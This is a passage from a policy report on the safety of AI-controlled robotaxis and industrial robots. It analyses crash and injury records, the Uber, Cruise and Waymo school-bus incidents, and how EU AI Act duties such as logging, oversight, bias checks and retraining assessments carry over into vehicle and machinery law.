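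From 2021 to 2024, 64 of the remaining crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their crash rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often (63% to 98%). Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. In most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, therefore, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which is the kind of rear-end crash its software can do least to prevent.

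The smaller sample provides only weak evidence about people outside cars. Three crashes involved cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected at the human rate. The interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers would have to almost four times as many. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the distance and show a large reduction for cyclists, so the earlier result may well be due to chance.

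The two comparisons use different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the insurance researchers, Teoh and colleagues, use 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human rate and weights it towards the areas where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues use police figures for the whole urban area and, instead of adding unreported crashes, leave out minor robotaxi crashes. Under both benchmarks, the cars have far fewer injury crashes in the city than average human drivers, but the estimated reduction is 90% in Waymo's comparison and 76% in the other.

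Insurance claims are consistent with this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles alone cannot explain the difference.

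Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which explains part of the reduction in injuries. The empty cars do not affect Waymo's separate comparison of airbag deployments, which were also 82% lower.

### What the record cannot show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a robotaxi in the period they studied. On the same city streets, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. That is higher than the national rate above, partly because it counts every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, 1.1 vehicles would be expected to be in a fatal crash over 50 million miles. Ordinary drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crash over that distance, so the robotaxis' record is little evidence that they are safer.

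In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. A crash like this counts against the fleet in the statistics, although better detection of signs or pedestrians would not have prevented it.

Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes, saying that its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But at the rate of 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of human driving would put about six vehicles in fatal crashes. Regulators could now learn something from a published count of Waymo's fatal crashes with an uncertainty interval, even a wide one.

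### Other fleets

Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' robotaxis are, and those companies publish few or no mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, that a person might have reported to the police, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across every US company that files reports. This can show that a fleet has an unusually large share of intersection crashes, for example. It can't show whether the fleet crashes more often overall, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every situation would have the same mix.

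The published rates also exclude freeways, which matters because some of Waymo's recent recalls concern faster roads. According to one NHTSA recall notice, Waymo's software could take a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a software remedy. In another recall, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, 2026). Until it had a software remedy for this problem, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. In November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

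### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Unlike crash rates, an investigation can show what failed in a car crash. The fault may lie in the AI component or in an interface, where information passes from the component to other software or to a person. It may also lie in the integration, meaning how the rest of the car acts on that information, or in the organisation that builds and runs the car.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The NTSB investigates US accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

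The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the investigation, as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels 100 metres in that time. By the stopping-distance formula used for the stop-sign car, it needs about 40 metres to stop on dry asphalt, including a second to react. The sensors detected her in time for the car to stop, but the AI component failed to recognise her as a pedestrian and predict her path.

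An interface fault made it worse. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the crash, explains that the software kept reclassifying the woman and reset her tracking history each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. It then began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had disabled hard emergency braking to avoid erratic stops. Full braking from 40 miles per hour would have cut the impact speed to about 7 miles per hour if applied immediately, or about 17 after a 0.2-second delay, by the same formula. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Both were integration decisions, and they removed conventional safeguards that could have compensated for the model's mistake.

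Uber was relying on the car's operator to brake, but she was looking at her phone. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The unit responsible had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor.

Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, a better AI component could also have saved her, without any change to the organisation. But the claim came from the company whose car had killed her, and its engineers by then knew the scene in detail.

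Arizona suspended Uber's tests in the state within days. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing such systems on public roads, according to NHTSA's reply (2020). In 2021, NHTSA instead required companies to report crashes.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked too late and hit her. It then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023).

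NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) identifies the faulty part as the "collision detection subsystem", which could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. Engineers hired by Cruise to review the crash found that the software had wrongly registered a side impact. The AI component had therefore lost track of the woman, an interface had passed on the wrong collision type, and the car's integration rules had made it move in response.

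A rule that the car must always stop where it is would have helped this pedestrian but could endanger other people, because a car in traffic has no simple safe state. A narrower rule would keep the car still whenever it had hit something and could not locate it.

After the crash, Cruise at first misrepresented what had happened, and California suspended its permits for driverless cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2023), the driverless cars would get new software before returning to service. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and to submit a plan for correcting its failings. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

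### Waymo and the school buses

In the US, drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped for such a bus, then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report.

In most of these cases, the car seems to have detected the bus. According to Waymo's recall report, the software has a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no harm until the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the road.

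A test of the object detector would have found nothing wrong. The old feature had worked acceptably with the old predictions, and the failure appeared only when engineers combined it with the new ones. It is therefore mainly an integration failure, although a change in the prediction software triggered it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

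The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The design let one wrong answer from a remote assistant override the car's correct decision to stop.

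Five human drivers passed the same bus. The robotaxi did no worse than the average motorist on that street, but a competent and careful driver would have remained stopped.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours, but Waymo did not, according to School Bus Fleet. The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Audacy (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny (2026). By early December, NHTSA had asked for information and begun to review the remedy,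 but had not ordered Waymo to stop driving near schools.

No car hit anyone, so none of these violations appears in Waymo's crash statistics. A regulator relying on those statistics alone would not have learned of the problem until a child was hurt.

### Where the failures arose

Sorting the failures takes judgement, because one mistake often leads to another. On the evidence above, they fall into these groups:

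| Case | AI component | Interface | Integration | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Did not recognise the pedestrian or predict her path | New labels erased her tracking history | No hard braking in an emergency | One inattentive operator; no formal safety plan |
| Cruise, 2023 | Did not detect the woman under the car | Passed on a side impact | Pulled over instead of staying still | Misrepresented the crash |
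| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Changed predictions of what the bus would do | None identified | Clearing the road took priority over waiting | Checks before release missed the fault |
| Waymo, January 2026 | Unclear why the car needed to ask | Remote assistant gave a wrong answer | One answer was enough to restart the car | Still under investigation |

A wrong output from the AI component was not enough to explain any of the four cases. This supports engineers who start from the whole vehicle, but the cases are a poor sample. They became famous partly because the companies handled them badly, and investigators look for management failures in almost every major accident. An ordinary crash in which a model misses a dark car at night would attract less attention.

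### Injuries from industrial robots

Records for robots are older and contain little about AI. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in the official register of fatal work injuries, fewer than two a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these deaths happened during maintenance.

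In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) examined the severe injuries that US employers had to report from 2015 to 2022. They found 77 accidents involving robots. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries in 54 of these accidents, and mobile robots caused 27 injuries in the other 23. Amputated fingers were common with stationary robots, and broken legs and feet with mobile ones.

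Many conventional safeguards do not protect maintenance technicians, who have to work inside the fence. A light barrier at the entrance does not protect someone who is already beside the robot arm when a colleague restarts it. Cutting the power and locking the switch would protect them, if people did it every time. The injury reports are often only a few sentences long, so they can't be used to reliably estimate the share of accidents in which someone had bypassed a guard.

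The official records have no field for whether a robot used a trained model. Most industrial robots in those years repeated programmed movements, so probably almost none of the cases involved machine learning. The records also omit the hours that robots worked, so nobody can calculate whether robots with trained models injure people more or less often than robots without them.

There are no useful statistics on humanoid robots, only allegations. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the US humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company. Gruendel alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Even if the account is accurate, the gash does not show whether a trained model, a motor controller or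 something else caused the malfunction.

The Machine Record, a private register of incidents with commercial robots, draws its cases from published sources. Such a register can reveal new kinds of accident, but it will miss accidents that companies do not disclose.

### Which views the records favour

Operating records for whole vehicles can replace some evidence about the AI. Waymo's records show that its cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the streets it serves, and they show this more convincingly than any test of its camera models could. They provide little evidence about deaths, freeways or the latest software release. They also cannot support the original decision to approve the cars, because they exist only once the cars are on the road.

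Requirements on the AI component would have addressed part of what went wrong in the Uber and Cruise crashes. Requiring the prediction software to recognise that a bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for other traffic might have prevented the school-bus violations, if someone had foreseen the need for it. A required detection score for single images would not have prevented them.

The Uber crash is the strongest evidence for conventional safeguards, because emergency braking was available but switched off. The Cruise and school-bus cases support them less. A car can follow the simple rule of staying stopped near a flashing school bus only if it recognises the bus, and in Austin a person cancelled the stop.

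These cases support the duty to keep logs, which appears in both the EU's AI-specific law and its sector law. Investigators could reconstruct the last 5.6 seconds before the Uber crash because the car had recorded them. The cases do not help much in choosing between the two kinds of law, since they all happened in the US, where neither applies.

Better data would narrow the disagreement. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month, place and whether the car was driverless. If companies also reported the software release, regulators could check whether crashes became more frequent after an update. Reports should also cover serious traffic violations that don't lead to a crash, which the injury and towing thresholds in the draft UN rules would miss. For robots, employers would need to record working hours, the state of the safety guards and whether a trained model controlled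 the movement.

With such reports from several companies, outside engineers could take a random sample of incidents and work out whether a better model, a test of the whole machine or a simple safeguard would have prevented each one. They would have to include minor incidents, and decide on these categories before they knew which companies were involved.

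## Which general AI obligations change, and which are lost

The EU AI Act sets about a dozen duties for high-risk AI, including keeping logs. Supporters of AI-specific law fear that sector law will drop some of these duties, while supporters of sector law expect it to keep the protection in a form that suits each machine. For cars and robots, sector law keeps most of the duties in some form. The duties most at risk are checking training data for bias and those that apply to companies using the machines.

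For self-driving cars, the nearest equivalents to the general AI obligations are in the European Commission's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 to add requirements for automated parking, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026). For robots, the equivalents are in the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements by August 2028.

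| Duty in the AI Act | Self-driving car | Industrial robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Safety concept, checked by the authority (Annex III, Part 2) | Maker's risk assessment (Annex III) |
| Training data and bias (Article 10) | None in the performance requirements | No quality standard yet |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Event recorder (Annex II, point 9) | Software versions and some safety decisions (Annex III, point 1.2.1) |
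| Information for users (Article 13) | Operating manual (Annex II, point 11) | Instructions for use (Annex III, point 1.7.4) |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Automatic safe stop and remote operator (Annex II, points 5 and 6) | Emergency stop and limits on movement (Annex III, points 1.2.4.3 and 1.2.1) |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Safety target and driving scenarios (Annex II, point 7; Annex III, Part 1) | Reliable control system (Annex III, point 1.2.1) |
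| Quality system, monitoring and incident reports (Articles 17, 72 and 73) | Safety management system and in-service reporting (Annex III, Parts 2 and 5) | Complaints register and corrective action (Article 10) |
| Duties of the company using the AI (Article 26) | Mostly national law | Workplace-safety law |

### Human oversight when there is no time to decide

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Where appropriate, they must be able to notice when it behaves oddly, avoid relying on it too much, override its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a button. These requirements suit an official who reads an AI recommendation before deciding on a benefit claim, but they don't suit emergency braking.

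The EU vehicle rules assume that a driverless car starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds. They use this figure to determine how late someone can enter the car's path and still be someone the car must avoid:

minimum time to collision = v / (2b) + r + t / 2

Here v is the difference in speed, b is the braking rate (6 metres per second squared), r is the time the car takes to start braking and t is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the result is 1.64 seconds. If a person had to approve the braking and took one second, the car would need 2.64 seconds and would travel almost 17 metres in that extra second.

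A stop button has the same weakness in a factory. In the earlier example, someone walking towards a robot arm from two metres away reaches it in 1.25 seconds. If a supervisor takes one second to press the button and the arm takes another half second to stop, the arm is still moving when the person reaches it.

Under Article 14, the provider can also build oversight measures into the system. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. People therefore exercise most of their control over fast machines before or after the critical moment.

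Engineers limit in advance what the machine may do. A driverless car must recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain and stop when it reaches them. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to stay within a defined task and movement space.

The car must also have a fallback, which the EU rules call a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car stops in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. Passengers can request the manoeuvre, so it is the closest equivalent to the AI Act's stop button, although the car chooses where to stop.

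After a crash, the car must aim to stop and perform the same manoeuvre. This wording might not have prevented the Cruise taxi from dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, because the taxi was trying to pull over to a safer place. A clearer rule would forbid any movement until the car had located everyone it might have hit.

### Remote operators and drivers

Remote assistance comes closest to the human review that Article 14 seems to be written for. Under the EU rules, a remote operator may not drive the car, but can ask it to stop or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator can also have it move to a nearby place at up to 6 kilometres per hour.

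These rules would probably allow the design that failed in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly answered a stationary Waymo's query about a school bus and the car drove on. They require cameras that let the operator assess the surroundings, and a record of the request and the reply. Guidance from DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, adds a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures. These safeguards would not necessarily catch one wrong answer in time, but a second confirmation before the car passes a possible school bus might.

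The UN rules are vaguer. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under proposed guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a remote operator supports tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake, while the system keeps doing all the driving. Authorities will find it hard to decide what training an operator needs until the rules define the job more precisely.

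Driver-assistance systems still rely on traditional human oversight. Under the UN rules for these systems, published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible and is supposed to compensate for the system's limits. The rules also include a warning that drivers may rely on the system too much. A legal duty to watch the road is weak evidence that the driver is watching it, since Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone.

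In some cars, the system may have to oversee the person. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in October 2026 that an automated system must respond when someone asks to take over. The system would hand over control gradually and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. This is sensible for a driver who has just woken up, but it limits the power to override that Article 14 describes.

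The most useful form of oversight may be the power to stop a whole fleet or production line. A person who cannot judge a single braking decision can still notice that cars keep passing school buses. For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, the Machinery Regulation lets a remote supervisor stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only with a view of the area. Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI to suspend a system that appears dangerous, but the Commission does not have to carry that article over into machinery law.

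### Accuracy becomes a safety target

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The EU vehicle rules suggest a target of one death per ten million hours of operation for the whole system, and let the maker use another measure if it can show that the car creates no unreasonable risk. They set no accuracy figure for any AI model.

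By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that target with 95% confidence, which would take a thousand cars almost seven years at 12 hours a day. Approval therefore depends on more limited requirements that an authority can test. For example, at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before any impact.

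These requirements are more informative about safety than a detection score, but they are limited too. Five kilometres per hour is slower than the walking speed robot standards assume, and much slower than a running child. The rules set no fixed limit for faster pedestrians. When the car can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch to reducing the harm only if the maker can show that this makes people safer.

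In a robot cell, the separation distance between robot and person depends partly on how accurate the person detector is, so a declared average would be of little use. The Commission could make Article 15 more useful for machinery than the original version by requiring makers to declare the detector's longest delay, position error and miss rate under stated conditions.

### Logs become event recorders

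Both kinds of sector law require records, but they store different things.

| Rules | What the machine records | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | 17 kinds of event, with the time, place and software version | Six months recommended, or 2,500 time stamps |
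| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Data on safety-related decisions by software | One year |
| Machinery Regulation, control systems in general | Interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after upload |

The vehicle list includes collisions, emergency braking, failures and messages to and from a remote operator, but not what the camera model detected. If a car missed a stop sign on an empty road, it might not trigger any listed event, so the recorder might contain no trace of the mistake. A busy car could also fill the memory early. At 50 events a day, 2,500 time stamps would last 50 days, although the maker must still follow any legal rules on how long the data must be available.

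The draft UN Regulation would go further under a correction proposed in April 2026, which would require saving images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026). That would cover the 5.6 seconds between the Uber car first detecting Elaine Herzberg and hitting her. Investigators could then compare the images with what the software did. But an unnoticed mistake would still leave no images, because it would not trigger the system to save them.

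The rules for crash recorders in automated cars are also unfinished. In February 2026, the UN group responsible for them postponed a decision while it examined their overlap with the new data storage rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026).

Article 12 of the AI Act is broad enough to cover a missed sign, but it leaves the provider to decide which events are relevant. The main advantage for workers is that Article 26 requires the employer to keep any logs under its control, so an accident investigator can ask the employer for them. Records under the Machinery Regulation are available only to national authorities checking conformity.

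### Duties that merge into existing systems

Risk management changes least. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reduce through the AI system's design or through technical information, and the maker can add those to the machine's existing hazard list. But Article 9's reminder to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups could get lost.

Carmakers already need much of what Articles 17, 72 and 73 require because the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, rely heavily on safety management and in-service monitoring. Some vehicle duties are stricter than the AI Act's. For example, the approval authority must ensure that the main technical documents stay available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, while the Act counts ten years from when the provider puts the system on the market.

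Incident reporting would also be stricter for cars. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. In the January draft of the UN rules, an injury that needed medical attention was enough.

Machinery law already expects robot makers to investigate complaints and correct dangerous products, but not to monitor every robot continuously. EUROGIP describes the lawmakers' aim as reorganising the obligations, not eliminating them, but the transfer would in practice add a monitoring duty.

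It would also be hard to fulfil. A robotaxi company usually runs its own cars and can collect their data, but a robot maker sells its product to a factory and may never see the robot's logs. The AI Act solves this by requiring the factory to monitor the system and, where relevant, report to the maker. The Commission has to carry over the maker's duties in Article 72, but not the factory's duties in Article 26.

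### When does a retrained model need a new check?

Waymo replaced its autumn 2025 software after about seven weeks. Makers would delay safety fixes as well as new features if every release needed a completely new approval, but without any new approvals, the original would soon no longer match the software in the car.

The EU vehicle rules rely on UN Regulation No. 156. It requires a carmaker to run an audited process for software updates and to assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the authority. An identification number links the software to its approval, and each recorded event must show which version was running.

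The weak point is that the manufacturer does the first assessment. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users, so an engineer who looked only for changes to the school bus rules might have found none. Rerunning the old safety tests on every release would be a better check, as long as those tests included a stopped school bus.

Under the AI Act, a change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a robot maker might plan to retrain its person detector every month and set the tests that each version must pass. A version that passes them would not normally need a new assessment, but one that also guides how the arm handles people's tools would, because the detector's purpose has changed.

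The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. An unplanned change qualifies if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. Suppose retraining made the detector miss crouching people. If the factory had to add a light barrier connected to the safety controls, the change would probably qualify. If the factory slowed the arm down instead, the change might not qualify, even though the detector had worsened just as much.

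The Commission cannot remove this difference through the delegated acts, because those acts can only add health and safety requirements to Annex III, and the definition is in Article 3. But it could require makers to describe planned retraining in advance, set pass marks for it, and repeat the tests after every update.

### Bias in pedestrian detection

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health and safety, and to take measures against them. The data must represent the people on whom the system will be used. Under Article 13, the instructions must include performance for specific groups where appropriate. The performance requirements in the EU vehicle rules do not mention training data. The Machinery Regulation requires some makers to describe the data behind sensor-based safety functions but sets no standard for those data.

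The evidence of a difference is strongest for children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors performed clearly worse on them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street images, and the detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations. The average miss rate for children was 20.14% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, since the study measures bias as the difference between two miss rates.

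Results on skin tone conflict. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found similar average miss rates for people with dark and light skin. Two earlier studies, summarised in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), found that older detectors did worse on people with darker skin, especially at night in one of the studies. The difference may depend on the detector, the lighting or the images, but there is too little research to decide. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* reports only "a very few studies" of bias in such systems.

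Gender differences in detection also depend on conditions. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, average miss rates for men and women were similar, but seven of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often in one set of night-time images. A maker that checked only the overall average would not have found this difference.

Part of the gap for children could come from their size. A child half as tall as an adult appears as tall in the image at 20 metres as the adult does at 40. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* therefore examines how a person's height in the image affects differences between groups. More pictures of children may help if the training data are unbalanced, but a sharper camera or a lower speed near schools may work better if size is the problem.

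A gap of 20 percentage points between the miss rates for adults and children in single images can become a much larger relative gap over a whole encounter. Suppose a detector misses adults in 10% of images and children in 30%, and the car needs to detect a person in at least six of 12 images, as in Pai's aircraft system. If misses are independent, the system fails for about 5 adults in 100,000 but for almost 4 children in 100. If one pedestrian in 20 is a child, the average miss rate is 11%, still below the 12.4% limit from Pai's formula.

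Tests of the whole car could reveal such a detector if they included enough runs. The EU rules let authorities take guidance from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, whose scenarios include a child-sized dummy. A car that failed for 4 children in 100 would have a more than 40% chance of passing all of 20 runs. The published studies tested detectors on single images, without the lidar and tracking that a car may have, so they do not show how often any car on sale would fail.

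Under another provision of the vehicle rules, a car that cannot avoid endangering someone's life must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. This rule governs only the choice between people the car has detected, so it does not protect against bias in detection, such as when a car detects a child too late.

The move to sector law may make it harder to test for bias. The AI Act allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. In recital 9, the European Parliament and Council say they extended this permission to AI systems in general. But under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in cars and machinery, and this permission is not one of them. A carmaker that wanted to label street images by ethnic origin might therefore need another legal basis, such as consent.

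The important groups are different in factories, where children should not be present but people kneel, carry boxes and use wheelchairs. The Commission could require a separate miss rate for each group and posture that the risk assessment identifies. Manufacturers could more easily satisfy a general instruction to use representative data by reporting an average miss rate.

### Duties of the companies that use the machines

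The AI Act calls a company that uses an AI system a deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people with enough authority
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and report the danger to the provider or distributor and the authorities
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
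- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

None of these duties is on the list that the Commission must carry into machinery law, and neither is the Act's Article 4 duty to support employees' understanding of AI. As Article 2(2) is worded, a factory would still owe the Article 4 duty to staff who use low-risk AI, but not to those who work beside a high-risk robot.

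Workplace-safety law covers much of what is lost. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to assess risks, train workers and consult them or their representatives when introducing new technology. Consultation gives workers more influence than the notice required by Article 26 of the AI Act. The 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to keep machines safe throughout their use and to have them inspected after events such as accidents and modifications. An employer who knows that a robot's detector misses people therefore cannot lawfully ignore the fault, even though the AI Act no longer applies.

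The directives are weaker on record-keeping and reporting. They do not require the employer to keep a robot's software logs or to tell its maker about a dangerous error that has hurt nobody. In the unions' forklift story, the driver stopped the truck in time, so there was no injury to report. The employer should still reassess the risk, but might have no data to explain what went wrong. The maker might never hear of the error, and other employers using the same forklift would then not learn about it.

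Workplace law also protects workers, not the public. For a robotaxi, the deployer is the company that runs the service. The EU approval rules require the maker to give this company an operating manual with the necessary checks and restrictions, but leave the safety of the service largely to national law. City residents' protection may therefore differ between countries, even when the cars have the same EU approval.

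The Commission probably cannot close this gap for robots by itself. Annex III sets requirements for the design of machines and for their instructions, so it is poorly suited to imposing duties on employers. The Commission could require robots to store their logs where the employer and safety representatives can read them, and to include a simple way to report near misses to the maker. Only other legislation could require employers to use these functions.

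### What the delegated acts would have to settle

On the present texts, the duties fall into these groups:

| Duty | Car | Robot | Text that would settle the robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and instructions | Largely unchanged | Largely unchanged | List the model's known weaknesses as hazards |
| Training data and bias | No clear equivalent | No equivalent yet | State miss rates for each relevant group and posture |
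| Logs | Changed in form | Changed in form | Cover frozen models; give the employer access |
| Human oversight | Changed in form | Changed in form | Name the limits and stops that count as oversight |
| Accuracy and robustness | Changed in form | Changed in form | Declare delay, position error and miss rate |
| Quality system, monitoring and incident reports | Largely unchanged | Mostly new | Explain how the maker gets data from factories |
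| Checks after retraining | Changed in form | Changed in form | Set tests for every planned update |
| Deployers' duties | Mostly left to national law | Partly covered by workplace law | Outside the Commission's power, except through design and instructions |

Even strict legal text might not cover a person detector that no longer learns and is built in by the robot arm's maker, because the detector may not count as high-risk. The maker could then leave out the logs and the figures for how often the detector misses people in each group.

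When the Commission next amends the approval rules for cars, it could require makers to report detection rates for children and adults separately, without having to set a new accuracy limit for every model. Authorities could then see whether the averages in a safety case hide an important difference between the two groups.

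## Who is responsible when a bought-in or general-purpose model controls the machine

A carmaker can report how often its detector misses children only if it can test the detector. To explain the result, it also needs to know which images the developer trained it on. All five views on embedded AI assume that someone has this kind of knowledge. Under the two legal views, the maker must document the model or list its weaknesses among the machine's hazards. A safety case for the whole car includes claims about the model, and component requirements need supporting tests. Even an engineer designing a conventional safeguard has to know the fastest movement the model can command.

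Many integrators buy the model instead of training it. Neither the supplier nor the integrator can then make the whole safety argument alone, because the supplier knows the model and the integrator knows the machine.

### How suppliers and integrators usually share the work

ISO 26262 has a method for "safety elements out of context", which are parts that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and tests the part against them. The integrator then checks that each assumption holds in the real vehicle. If an assumption does not hold, someone has to change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference is harmless.

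Suppose a supplier sells a camera unit that detects stop signs. The supplier assumes that the car drives at no more than 30 miles per hour and that the road may be wet, so it tests whether the unit detects signs from 50.72 metres, the stopping distance at that speed. A carmaker then wants to use the unit in a car that drives at 40 miles per hour. With the same one-second reaction time and wet-road friction of 0.25, that car needs 84 metres to stop. The engineers can see the mismatch before anyone drives the car.

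The integrator needs to know how a part performs, but not how it works inside. A robot maker that buys a light barrier needs its response time and performance level, and can put the response time into the separation formula. A specialised person detector could come with similar figures for its longest delay, position error and miss rate, measured at a stated camera height and for stated postures. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on a comparable exchange of information between the AI team and the vehicle team.

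### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

The developer of a general-purpose model trains it for many tasks and usually states no assumptions about vehicle speed or camera height that the integrator could check. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a robot's tasks and hands the movement to whichever action model the developer has connected. Google offers the model to developers through a public programming interface and cannot know each robot's weight or stopping time. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents the wider model family as suitable for robots of every shape and size.

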